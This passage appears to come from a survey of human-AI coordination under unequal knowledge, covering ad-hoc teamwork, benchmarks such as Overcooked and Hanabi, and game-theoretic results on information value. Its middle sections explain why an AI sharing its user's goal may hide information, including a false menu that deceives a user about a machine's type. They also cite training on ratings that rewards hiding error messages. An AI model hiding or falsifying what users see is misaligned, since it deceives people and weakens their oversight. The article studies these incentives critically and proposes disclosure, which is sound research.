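In simulation, when the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version of the AI without the sharing step scored lower in the second half. The AI's success with people, mentioned earlier, comes from a study of 119 participants, who each played three four-minute rounds. But the AI can recognise only partners who resemble those in its training data. It also did worse than a simpler AI with simulated partners in the Forced Coordination kitchen, scoring 57 against 79 in one comparison. The researchers suspect that the AI had trained too much with partners who played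 badly.

People also adapt to what the AI does, and training with partners who have fixed habits gives the AI no practice at handling this. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) provides that practice by training in stages. It starts with hand-written cooks who each stick to one of three recipes, trains a group of partners to adapt to those cooks, then freezes the group and trains the final AI with it. Because the AI and its partners never learn at the same time, they can't develop a private code. The AI completed 82% of its games with adaptive partners it had not met, compared with 35% to 56% for existing methods. When the existing methods were trained in the same stages, they completed 68% to 92%, so the gain came largely from the training partners.

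When some partners could make only certain recipes, the AI learned to check without words what its partner could make. It often picked up one ingredient and held it. Partners who could make that recipe fetched the matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who couldn't. When the partner couldn't make the recipe, the AI switched to another in 61% of cases. Only 21% of the games in which it switched succeeded, but none did when it failed to switch. Overall, it completed 77% of games with such partners, compared with 28% to 41% for the existing methods under their original training.

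Twenty-five people also played ten games with this AI and ten with the strongest existing one. They delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with the new AI and 52.0% with the existing one, and only the new AI's results improved over a round of five games. But none of these people had a hidden goal, and Biswas and colleagues leave private information and hidden goals to future work.

A partner's abilities are also private information, and a lack of ability can look like a preference. A person who leaves a heavy box for the robot may be dividing up the work sensibly or may be unable to lift it. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a partner by a list of yes-or-no abilities. The AI guesses different lists, simulates how a pair with those abilities would do the job, and favours the guesses whose simulations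 resemble what happened. It can then reuse the estimate in a different task. The original version compared people with a single ideal plan, which worked poorly on 225 recorded Overcooked games by 15 people because people cook in many different ways. Comparing them with a range of plausible plans improved the estimates substantially.

### What the records leave out

An AI that learns from recordings also faces the earlier problem that the recordings leave out what the human knew. In the earlier tomato example, tomato soup pays 40 with the bonus on and 10 with it off, onion soup always pays 20, and the bonus is on 30% of the time. If an informed human leads every recorded game and chooses correctly, tomato soup always earns 40 in the records and onion soup always earns 20. An AI that learns from these averages will conclude that it should always make tomato soup, but doing so would earn an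 average of only 19, less than the 20 it would get from onion soup.

More recordings won't help, since they will all show the same pattern. Statisticians call the missing fact an unobserved confounder because it affects both the choice and the result. One remedy is an instrument, something that changes the choice but is unrelated to the missing fact. If the onion dispenser had sometimes been empty for reasons unrelated to the bonus, the cooks would have had to make tomato soup whether or not the bonus was on, and those games would have averaged the correct 19.

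*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Human-Guided Human-Machine Interaction with Private Information* uses the human's previous action as an instrumental variable, since it affects what the machine does next. A standard instrumental variable must affect the result only through the machine's action, but a player's last move often affects the score directly. The paper therefore replaces this condition with other assumptions about how the missing information affects actions and rewards. It tests the method only in simulation.

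The method would not fit a typical hidden bonus. The 2022 preprint of the paper, in which the missing information is the machine's, assumes that the private information at each step is independent of the past once the other recorded facts are known. A rule that lasts a whole game breaks this assumption, and so does a lasting dislike of onions. In both cases, the previous action depends on the same secret as the current one.

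### Where inference fails

Even with complete records, an AI can draw the wrong conclusion if people don't act as its model assumes. In the example with two tomato pick-ups, suppose the tomatoes are closer, so that even a human who wants onion soup picks one up with probability 0.7, while the AI still assumes 0.3. The correct probability of tomato soup is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.49) = 0.57. The AI calculates 0.88 and helps, expecting to gain 5.1 points when the true expectation is a loss of 7.3. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before those models lead to wrong conclusions about the reward, but also says that no simple model can fully capture how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

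Other failures occur even when the model is right, because two goals can produce the same actions. If the human would pick up tomatoes with probability 0.8 under either goal, the AI's belief stays at 0.5 however long it watches. Sometimes the ambiguity is temporary. In a kitchen from *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), all three recipes need both onion and tomato, so a pot with one of each fits every recipe until the next ingredient or the start of cooking shows which one the human is making. But a human who cooks only tomatoes because of a secret bonus may never behave differently from one who dislikes onions. The AI can give both the same help for now, but if the bonus ends, only the human who was earning it will go back to onions.

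Expecting people to be perfectly rational makes this worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected its simulated teacher to be. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, while one that expected perfection could not distinguish between rewards that led to the same best path. The robot learned most when it expected the teacher to be good but fallible, because it could then learn about the reward from a small detour.

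Finally, the true goal may not be among those the AI considers. Suppose the human knows that a soup earns double points when the human delivers it, but the AI considers only which ingredients the human might prefer. The AI will become more certain about the ingredients and keep delivering the soups itself, losing the team 20 points each time. It is now the unaware partner, and it has no reason to ask who should deliver because it has no doubt about the answer.

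## Can an AI that shares its partner's goal have reason to hide information?

In the examples so far, the team lost points because one partner lacked a fact. An AI that has exactly the same goal as its human partner usually has good reason to share what it knows, but in some cooperative games it scores best by hiding information.

### When more information helps

If getting a fact takes no time or points, a person deciding alone never does worse, on average, by learning it before choosing, because they can ignore it. If a single cook chose both ingredients in the first tomato example, learning whether the bonus was on would raise the average score from 20 to 26. If the fact had no bearing on the choice, the average would stay the same.

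Knowing more can leave a player worse off when there are other players, because they react to what that player knows. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes two firms that make the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production is free. If the firms choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm instead sees the other's output before choosing, the firm that moves first makes 6 units. The better-informed firm's best response is to make 3, the price falls to 3, and that firm earns 9.

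It loses because its rival knows it will look. If it had looked in secret, the rival would still have produced 4 units and both would have earned 16. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that examples like this one compare two different games. In a larger game that contains both, a player cannot end up worse off if only that player becomes better informed.

Public information can hurt everyone. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will ruin one of their fields, but not which. If they dislike risk, they'll agree to share the surviving harvest. A forecast that identifies the field ends the deal, because the farmer whose field is safe no longer wants to share. Beforehand, both farmers would therefore prefer not to hear the forecast. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies how much power an outsider, the "maven",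 gains from having relevant information and being able to change the outcome of a game by choosing what to tell the players.

More information is less likely to hurt players who share a score. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) proves that when a single outcome is best for everyone, the players can reach it in an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their own strategy alone, and no equilibrium with less information pays anyone more. Cooperative games always meet this condition because the players rank all outcomes the same way. *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) compares the best payoffs that players with a common interest can reach under different sets of signals. A signal can help these players by telling them about the world or just by helping them match their actions.

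These results describe the best the players could do, which may not be what they do. If both cooks know whether the bonus is on, they can earn 26. But they could settle on onion when it is on and tomato when it is off, which averages 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13. Neither cook can improve on this alone, since a mismatch scores 0. Yet they would earn 20 by knowing nothing and always choosing onion. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) warn in *'I Don't Want to Know !'* that information can do harm even in coordination games.

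The 2003 and 2010 results also cover only games in which everyone acts once, at the same time. In a longer game, one player's actions can change what the other sees.

### What counts as interference

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study this longer kind of game in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. As in an ordinary assistance game, only the human knows the reward parameter θ. But the players don't necessarily see the whole state, and each may see a different part of it, so the AI can also have private information. For example, the state may include a hidden bonus that only the AI observes. Mathematically, the game is a two-player Dec-POMDP with θ added.

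To define interference, Emmons and colleagues first need a way to compare signals. Let P(· | s) be the probabilities of what the human sees in state *s* under one signal, and P̂(· | s) the same for another. The first signal is at least as informative if there is a function F, possibly with some randomness, that turns it into the second:

if X is drawn from P(· | s), then F(X) has the distribution P̂(· | s), for every state *s*.

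One signal is strictly more informative than another if the second can be produced from the first but the first can't be produced from the second. Suppose one lamp is right 90% of the time about whether the bonus is on, and another is right 70% of the time. Someone who sees the better lamp can imitate the worse one, without knowing whether the bonus is on, by reversing the better lamp's reading at random a quarter of the time, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. Someone who sees only the worse lamp has no way to imitate the better one.

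An AI action is observation interference if some other action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but would give the human a strictly more informative signal, whatever the human does. Covering a notice about the bonus is interference if leaving it uncovered would change nothing else. Blocking the path to the onions is not interference, because it changes where the cooks can go. Observation interference is therefore a narrower category than manipulation. The definition is also crude in places, since it would still count covering a notice the human has already read.

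An AI with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes. In an example from the paper, an AI tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors, on a remote machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human does nothing and earns 0. If the AI turns logging on first, the human runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the pair averages 0.5, so the best AI reveals its own errors. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human ratings, where earlier work found that an AI can have an incentive to hide error messages.

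The general proof uses the function F. Suppose that an optimal AI sometimes hides something. If it took the more informative action each time instead, the human could apply F to the result and act on the blurred version. The pair would then play exactly as before and earn the same reward. If the AI has no private information, the human knows when to blur because they can work out everything the AI's choice depended on.

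### Hiding as a way of telling

The proof no longer holds when the AI knows something that the human doesn't. In the paper's next example, a user asks a computer for a list of available CUDA versions. Of the ten versions, some are available, and some of those are compatible with the other software on the machine. The AI knows which ones are compatible, but its only possible action is to remove versions from the list before the user sees it. The user and the AI each get a reward of 1 if the user installs a version that is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

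Suppose four versions are available and only one is compatible. A user who sees the full list has a one-in-four chance of picking the right version. If the AI removes the other three, the user will pick the right one. Removing a version is interference, because anyone with the full list could produce the shorter one by crossing that version out. Yet every optimal pair of policies in this game requires the AI to remove versions. The user only has to take the list at face value and pick something on it, so the method needs no private code and would work at a first meeting.

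The pair does better when the human sees less, which seems to contradict the results on cooperative games. Emmons and colleagues resolve the contradiction by judging the AI's policy as a whole. A user who knows that the AI removes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which they could not learn from the full list. They no longer learn which incompatible versions are available, so neither list can be reconstructed from the other. The policy as a whole therefore does not count as interference, although its individual actions do.

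They give a similar example with a thermometer that shows a random number below zero when it is cold and a random number above zero when it is warm. An AI with better information could replace each reading with its own estimate of the temperature. This destroys the original readings, but someone who knows what the AI is doing learns more about the temperature from its estimates.

Emmons and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has an optimal pair of policies without interference at the policy level. At each step, they choose the optimal AI policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the state, as measured by entropy. If a more informative policy had the same effect on the task, it would also be optimal, because the human could blur its signals as before. But it would leave the human less uncertain than the chosen policy does, which contradicts the choice.

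At this level, an omission can also be interference. Suppose an AI knows that a door is locked. It could show the human this by visibly trying the handle, without changing anything, so not trying it counts as interference. For the same reason, keeping quiet about a hidden bonus is interference when mentioning it would have no other effect on the game.

The AI also has no need to hide anything if it can send the human everything it observes, because there is then an optimal pair of policies in which it shows the full list and says which versions are compatible. The human has good reason to believe it because they share a reward. However, MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk (messages that don't directly affect payoffs) show that there is always another equilibrium in which the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them.

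Emmons and colleagues doubt that a communication channel would solve the problem in practice, because reading messages takes time and people may misunderstand them. They therefore expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text.

### Hiding as a way of asking

An AI may also hide information to learn what the human wants. In the paper's example, a user has to choose one of two computers for a job. Some computers are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs) made by either AMD or Intel. The user cares a lot about whether the computer uses a GPU or a CPU, and a little about whether a CPU is from AMD or Intel. The AI doesn't know either preference, but it will later have to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for the user.

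Suppose both computers on offer are CPU machines, one AMD and one Intel. The right brand earns 1 now, and the right type of machine earns 10 later. The AI can show the user the true menu, or it can make one computer look like a GPU machine. If the AI considers every combination of preferences equally likely, the averages are as follows.

| What the user sees | Reward now | What the AI learns | Reward later | Total |
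|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD or Intel (true) | 1 | Favourite brand | 5 | 6 |
| GPU or CPU (false) | 0.5 | Favourite type | 10 | 10.5 |

The false menu halves the chance that the user gets their favourite brand, but it reveals the preference that matters more.

This kind of hiding is interference at both levels, so it still counts when the whole policy is judged. Letting the AI send messages doesn't help, because the AI lacks information that the human has. A channel from the human to the AI does help, because it lets the human state a preference. Emmons and colleagues prove that with channels in both directions, the pair can play optimally without interference while the human takes everything at face value.

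The AI would also have no incentive to hide information if the human played optimally. Shown the true menu, the human could pick the first computer to signal a preference for GPUs and the second to signal a preference for CPUs. This yields the same 10.5, but the two players must have agreed on the code beforehand, and the human must ignore which machine they like. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible and assume instead that a person whose choice can't affect the state will pick the option with the highest immediate reward.

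For a single decision, the AI could simply ask, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind an assistant that makes many decisions.

### Hiding to prevent mistakes

The remaining incentive needs no private information on either side, only a human who makes mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses each action with probability proportional to

exp(β × expected reward).

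When β is close to 0, the person chooses almost at random. As β grows, the person chooses the best option more reliably. Mistakes are always more likely when the options are close in value.

In the paper's example, a user has to choose between two settings for a command. One setting is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal chances. The AI can show the full manual, which states exactly what each setting is worth, or a short summary, which states only which one is better. With the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4. For β = 1, the results are:

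- With the full manual, the user picks the wrong setting 0.1% of the time when the difference is 7 and 27% of the time when it is 1. The average reward is 3.86.
- With the summary, the user always sees a difference of 4 and picks the wrong setting 1.8% of the time. The average reward is 3.93.

The size of the difference doesn't affect which setting to choose, so a perfect decision-maker would earn 4 with or without knowing it. The AI would therefore have no reason to hide the size from an optimal human. Adding a communication channel would not remove the incentive to hide information, because the AI can already tell the user everything, and the extra information causes the mistakes.

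The simulated user in Emmons and colleagues' model reads both the manual and the summary perfectly, but becomes careless on learning that little is at stake. The model therefore doesn't include their explanation for the result, which is that the manual is more complicated and easier to misread. The effect is also small, since the summary never adds more than about 0.09 to the average reward at any value of β, and it reverses for very unreliable people. At β = 0.1, the manual averages 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because learning that 7 points are at stake helps a user who chooses almost at random more than learning that only 1 is at stake harms them. An AI that used this model would give the summary to careful users and the manual to careless ones, which is probably the opposite of what a good teacher would do. A model in which people tire of reading might support short summaries better.

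### How much is worth hiding?

To see how these incentives trade off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a game in which the human chooses one of five products. Each product is worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the AI sees the second number for some of them. The AI then hides a fixed number of products, and the human chooses among the rest using the first numbers alone. The AI's best strategy is to hide the products with the lowest second numbers, counting any number it can't see as 0.5.

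They ran 30,000 trials to estimate the average payoff in each setting. They varied the number of hidden products from 0 to 4, the number of products the AI had private information about from 0 to 5, and β from 0.01 to 100. The trade-off is easiest to see with a human who always picks the highest visible number, because the average scores can then be calculated exactly.

| Products hidden | AI sees no second numbers | AI sees two | AI sees all five |
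|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

An AI that sees none of the five numbers should hide nothing, because hiding could only take good options away. One that sees two of the numbers should hide one product, and one that sees all five should hide two or three. Hiding more would waste what the human knows. In the simulations, too, the incentive to hide grew as the AI had more private information.

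How much the AI should hide also depends on how reliable the human is. With β at 0.01 and two private numbers, the AI did best to hide four products, which amounts to making the choice itself. This was true even though the AI knew less than the human, because the human made almost no use of what they knew. With more reliable humans, the AI did best to hide fewer products.

The simulated human infers nothing from a missing product, and the AI can't state its numbers. If the AI could state all five, a careful human would choose the product with the highest sum and would get 1.48 on average. Hiding products gives a little over half of the benefit of the AI's knowledge, while telling the human the numbers would give all of it.

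### Does the human know what the AI is doing?

Emmons and colleagues call all of this interference rather than deception, because a human who knows the AI's policy can still have calibrated beliefs. Beliefs are calibrated if, for example, the things the human considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time. The human can form such beliefs by treating the AI as part of the environment and applying Bayes' rule.

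Suppose the bonus is on in 30% of games, and the AI covers the notice in every game without a bonus and in a fifth of the games with one. A human who knows this and finds the notice covered can calculate the chance of a bonus as

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.08.

They know less than if they had read the notice, but they aren't misled. A human who thinks the AI covers notices at random will keep their estimate at 0.3, which is far too high.

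The human needs only calibrated probabilities for the policies the AI might follow, not certainty about which one it follows. If the AI changes its policy between games, the human also has to know the rule for those changes.

Few users of a real assistant could meet these conditions, because they have not seen its policy and an update can change it without their knowing how. A partner who has never considered that an assistant might shorten a list is in an even worse position. That partner assigns the policy zero probability, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

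In the paper's own examples, hiding information is useful at a first meeting because the human takes what they see at face value, but such a human does not have calibrated beliefs. The user with the shortened CUDA list installs the right version but wrongly concludes that the others are unavailable. This does no harm if the game ends there, but the user may need one of those versions for another project and never look for it. The false menu is harder to defend, because a user who believes they have been given a GPU machine has been deceived in the ordinary sense, whatever a better-informed user might have worked out.

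*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) also gives each player private information. The human knows the reward, and the AI knows something about the observations. The human corrects the AI based on their current belief, so the model allows for the human to be mistaken. But it still derives each player's belief from a joint probability distribution over both players' private information, which most people could not specify for the software they use.

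Emmons and colleagues did not test their theory on people, and the nearest experiments concern a slightly different skill, choosing not to learn something oneself. Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, showed pairs of participants two possible games and let each person choose whether to find out which one they would play. The other player learned of this choice before the game began. Participants understood that staying ignorant could lead their partner to cooperate more, and their choices fitted the predictions of rational behaviour. In the bargaining experiment in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, people also learned to commit to not seeing the other side's demand, but only after a substantial time.

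People can evidently reason about who knows what, at least with practice. But in Kandel and colleagues' experiment, the researchers told each player what the other had chosen to know. A person whose AI has removed something from a list without telling them must suspect the removal before they can reason about it.

The gap is likely to matter more as people delegate more work to AI. Emmons and colleagues point out that assistants already search the web and return only a summary, so the user never sees most of what the AI read. They suggest that future systems could disclose when they are interfering and let users override it. For the CUDA list, a note that the AI has hidden three incompatible versions, with a button to show them, would keep the benefit of the short list without requiring the user to know the AI's policy. A summary could similarly link to the full manual. The false menu would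 not work if disclosed, because a user who knows that the GPU machine isn't real is just answering a question about which type they prefer.

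## Do the standard benchmarks test unequal knowledge?

Researchers mostly compare cooperative agents in Overcooked-AI, the 2019 kitchen game used in many of the experiments described so far, and Hanabi, a card game that became a standard AI benchmark in 2020. In Overcooked-AI, both cooks see everything, so the score measures how well they share the space and divide the work. In Hanabi, each player sees the other's cards but not their own, so the score also depends on how well the players pass on what they know.

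*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that use Overcooked, the game without private information, to study zero-shot coordination.

### Unfamiliar states in the original kitchen

Agents from separate training runs often fail together in Overcooked-AI. Gessler and colleagues found that much of this failure comes from agents reaching situations they didn't encounter in training, rather than from each run settling on its own conventions. When they played with the trained agents in Carroll and colleagues' online demo, they could disrupt them just by leaving plates on several counters. The agents stood in a corner, or kept putting down and picking up the same onion, although they could do every step needed to make another soup.

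The earlier toy game with the numbered lamps shows the same failure. Agents from ten separate self-play runs did badly when they swapped partners, even though Bob needs no code to read the lamps. They did badly because each Bob had practised only with the lamps that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

Gessler and colleagues tested this explanation in the kitchen by training ten agents per layout in ordinary self-play and ten more from varied starting states. All pairs in the second group played trial games, and the researchers saved every tenth state. Each agent then trained with itself, starting from randomly chosen saved states. The researchers repeated this cycle ten times. No two agents trained together, so they had no chance to develop a shared code.

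| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Gap | Varied starts, self-play | Varied starts, cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |

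(The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.) Two layouts already had almost no gap. Varied starts nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination. Coordination Ring still has a gap of 71, although its cross-play score more than doubled. The gap remains partly because some agents found a faster way of working, worth about 300 points, which raised the self-play average.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked-AI is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. That conclusion is a little too strong for the two layouts where a sizeable gap remained, because agents do develop some conventions there. In Coordination Ring, Zhang and colleagues found that some separately trained agents set off clockwise and others anticlockwise from the same position, so an agent can't learn from varied practice which way a stranger will go.

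The original kitchen is still a reasonable test of cooperation with people, who vary more in skill and habits than agents trained by the same method. Zhang and colleagues use it this way to test their own method. They first train several agents in self-play across many randomly generated kitchens, and save copies from early, middle and late in training. They then train a new agent with these fixed copies as partners, again in random kitchens. The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what its partner is about to do.

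In their experiment, 73 people recruited online played a 200-step game with each of six AIs, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Pairs with the new agent scored significantly higher than pairs with any of the other five. Four of those five had trained in the kitchen used for the test, but the new agent had not.

The new agent also responds to one kind of private information, the partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the nearer pot needs two more onions and the farther one needs one. With a partner from late in training, the agent tends to put its onion in the nearer pot and leave the partner to add the last one. With a partner from early in training, it is more likely to finish the farther pot itself, so that at least one soup starts cooking. When the agent played with people, its internal estimate of their skill loosely matched their self-reported experience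 with Overcooked.

### A recipe that only one cook can see

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to add private information about the task to the kitchen game. In their experiments, each cook sees only two cells in every direction and starts from a random position. A sign shows which soup to make, and the order can change after every delivery. The right soup earns 20 points and the wrong one loses 20. With this penalty, a cook who cannot see the sign averages zero by ignoring the partner and alternating between the two possible soups, a strategy that would otherwise earn points.

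The benchmark has three families of layouts, which differ in how the informed cook can get the recipe across.

In the Grounded Coordination layouts, the informed cook can signal without losing points, for example by leaving an ingredient on a counter, or give up points to press a button that displays the recipe. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small game with the same trade-off. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob earns the pair 10 points for naming it correctly and loses them 10 for a mistake. Alice can send "on" or "off" freely or lose 3 points to show Bob the animal, and either player can quit for 1 point. A pair with a private code earns 10, but if two pairs with opposite codes swap partners, each new pair gets −10. Showing the animal earns only 7, so agents that train only with their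 own partners learn not to do it, even though it works with any Bob who names what he sees.

The Test-Time Protocol Formation layouts have no such button, but both cooks can see whether a delivery was correct. If the informed cook puts an onion on the counter for one recipe and broccoli for the other, a stranger who guesses what this means will be right half the time, so the first delivery scores zero on average. The feedback then shows which recipe each ingredient stands for, and every later soup can earn 20. The pair has to agree on a code during the game, and no fixed way of reading the signals will work with every partner.

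The Demo Cook layouts have neither the button nor the feedback, so the informed cook can show the recipe only by starting to make the right soup. The partner has to work out the recipe from what goes into the pot. This resembles the earlier example of the cook who picks tomato in plain view.

### Private codes fail with strangers

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four methods. The table gives the scores in the simpler layout of each family, with self-play first and cross-play second.

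| Training method | Grounded Coordination | Test-Time Protocol Formation | Demo Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play from varied starts | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

In recorded games, ordinary self-play agents signaled the recipe to their partners by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. A partner that used a different code either stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. The cross-play score of −55 is worse than guessing, so misreading a signal did more harm here than having no signal.

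Varied starting states no longer solve the problem, except partly in Demo Cook, where they cut the gap from 138 to 54. The simple Demo Cook layout therefore still tests, to a considerable extent, whether agents can handle unfamiliar states. The other two layouts better test whether a cook can pass on the recipe.

Other-play is designed to prevent arbitrary codes. In each training game, it randomly swaps the names of interchangeable things separately for each agent, so what is onion to one may be broccoli to the other. A rule such as "a step to the left means onion" then fails half the time, and the agents stop using it. But with two ingredients, at least two codes survive the swapping. The informed cook can always put out the ingredient that the recipe needs, or always put out the other one. Either code works whatever the ingredients are called, but if the partners use different codes, they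 will always cook the wrong soup. This may be one reason other-play's scores stay close to zero. The method also requires researchers to specify which things are interchangeable, and these differ between Overcooked layouts.

Fictitious co-play trains one agent to respond to a fixed group of partners. Gessler and colleagues used eight self-play agents, with three copies of each from different stages of training, so that the partners varied in skill as well as habits. Fictitious co-play was the only method with a clearly positive cross-play score in the simple grounded layout, but that score was worth little more than two correct soups. The agents it trained also did poorly with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues suspect that a larger group of partners would help.

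### Newer training methods

Later studies have improved on these numbers, but each covers only one of the six layouts, and they use different baselines. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

*Expected Return Symmetries*, by Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), lets other-play work without a list of interchangeable things. The agent first trains several good policies. It then searches for ways to relabel observations and actions that leave those policies' scores roughly unchanged, even if the relabelled things are not truly interchangeable in the game. Other-play uses these relabellings in place of the list.

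In the simple grounded layout, this raised the cross-play score from 6.7 to 15.8. The ordinary agents' self-play score of 162 is close to the 154 that Gessler and colleagues reported, but their cross-play score is far from the earlier −55. Muglich and colleagues trained only five ordinary agents, and found that any two of them were either highly compatible or incompatible. With so few agents, the average depends heavily on how many happen to share a code. The gap between self-play and cross-play shrank mainly because the new agents' self-play score fell to 28, less than two soups are worth. The new agents had given up a code that worked with their own partners and had not found a good replacement.

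*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each agent an extra signal, a map of where its partner's neural network is directing attention. The signal works like gaze, which lets people who have never met agree on an object by looking at it and following each other's eyes. Training rewards each agent for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next. In a small game where two players must choose the same card out of five, these agents succeeded in 82% of games with strangers, while ordinary self-play and other-play agents did no better than chance.

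The results in the simple Demo Cook layout are closer together:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 168 | 104 |
| Other-play | not given | 117 |
| High-entropy training (best cross-play setting) | not given | 125 |
| Joint-attention other-play | 143 | 132 |

Other-play had scored only 47 in the original study, and most of the improvement to 132 came from a change in how the agents see the kitchen. Gessler and colleagues' agents saw a map of the whole kitchen, which allowed them to form conventions about fixed positions, while Benintendi and colleagues centred the view on the agent. Ordinary self-play agents get similar self-play scores in the two studies, so the reward scales probably match, but the change in view makes it misleading to compare 132 with 47. Other-play's lead over high-entropy training is also smaller than the uncertainty in that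 method's score, which has a standard error of 14.

Sharing attention gives the agents a channel that the original benchmark did not have. Benintendi and colleagues shared only the part of the map that the receiver could see, so that it would not give away the recipe directly. In the Demo Cook games, the two cooks' views overlapped for 262 of the 400 steps, so the channel was often unavailable. All the partners were AI agents, and a person has no such map to send. An eye tracker might provide a rough substitute, but the study did not test whether people could use the signal.

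Neither study tested the Test-Time Protocol Formation layouts, where a pair has to invent a code while playing.

### Secrets on both sides in Hanabi

In Hanabi, each player sees their partner's cards but not their own, so each is both the informed and the uninformed partner. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team has to build each colour in order. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or give a hint. A hint names a colour or number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, which players can recover by discarding. The maximum score is 25, and a third wrong play ends the game, usually with a score of zero.

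Agents that train together have almost mastered the game. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports an average score of 24.65 out of 25 for two players who both search ahead before moving. A perfect average is impossible because some deals can't be won with a full score.

Coordination with agents from other training runs was much harder until recently. The high-entropy method that Forkel and colleagues studied simply gives agents a larger bonus during training for keeping their choices varied, which stops them from committing early to an arbitrary code. After training, each agent takes the action it considers most likely. With a small bonus, two-player teams averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a bonus five times as large, they averaged 24.48 and 24.45. For comparison, Muglich and colleagues' learned relabellings reached 21.64 in cross-play.

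High-entropy training can fail when the only reliable signal uses up many points. In the game with the cat and the dog, suppose Bob names the animal correctly with probability *q* after seeing it. If showing it takes 3 points, Alice expects 20*q* − 13, which is more than the 1 point she gets for quitting if *q* exceeds 0.7. If showing it takes 8 points, *q* has to exceed 0.95. The entropy bonus makes Bob choose somewhat randomly during training, so Alice learns to quit, even though a reliable pair would earn 2 points by showing the animal. A button in the kitchen that takes many points to press could create the same problem.

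### How much passes between people?

A high cross-play score does not guarantee that an agent will play well with people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tests this with artificial stand-ins for human players. The stand-ins are neural networks trained on more than 100,000 two-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved with reinforcement learning that penalised moves a human would be unlikely to make. In games held back from training, the networks' first choice matched the human's move 63% of the time. Anyone can enter an agent to play 1,000 games with them.

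The best entrant in the first results averaged 21.0, close to the 22.8 that the stand-ins scored with each other. It used off-belief learning, which trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a simpler player had made them. At the first level, that simpler player moves at random, so a hint means only what it literally states. Each further level assumes a partner from the level below. According to Forkel and colleagues, the original agents of the same level averaged 23.8 in cross-play, almost three points more than they did with the stand-ins. The other methods scored lower, with fictitious co-play averaging 14.0, other-play 13.9 and ordinary self-play 10.2.

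Over 100 games, the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.4, or 9.9 when given a written description of the players' conventions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found that the best language models it tested played about as well in self-play as the lower quartile of human players. Both studies used models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The games used to build the stand-ins all follow a published family of conventions, so the challenge measures how well an agent coordinates with one community of experienced players. Someone playing Hanabi for the first time would not know these conventions.

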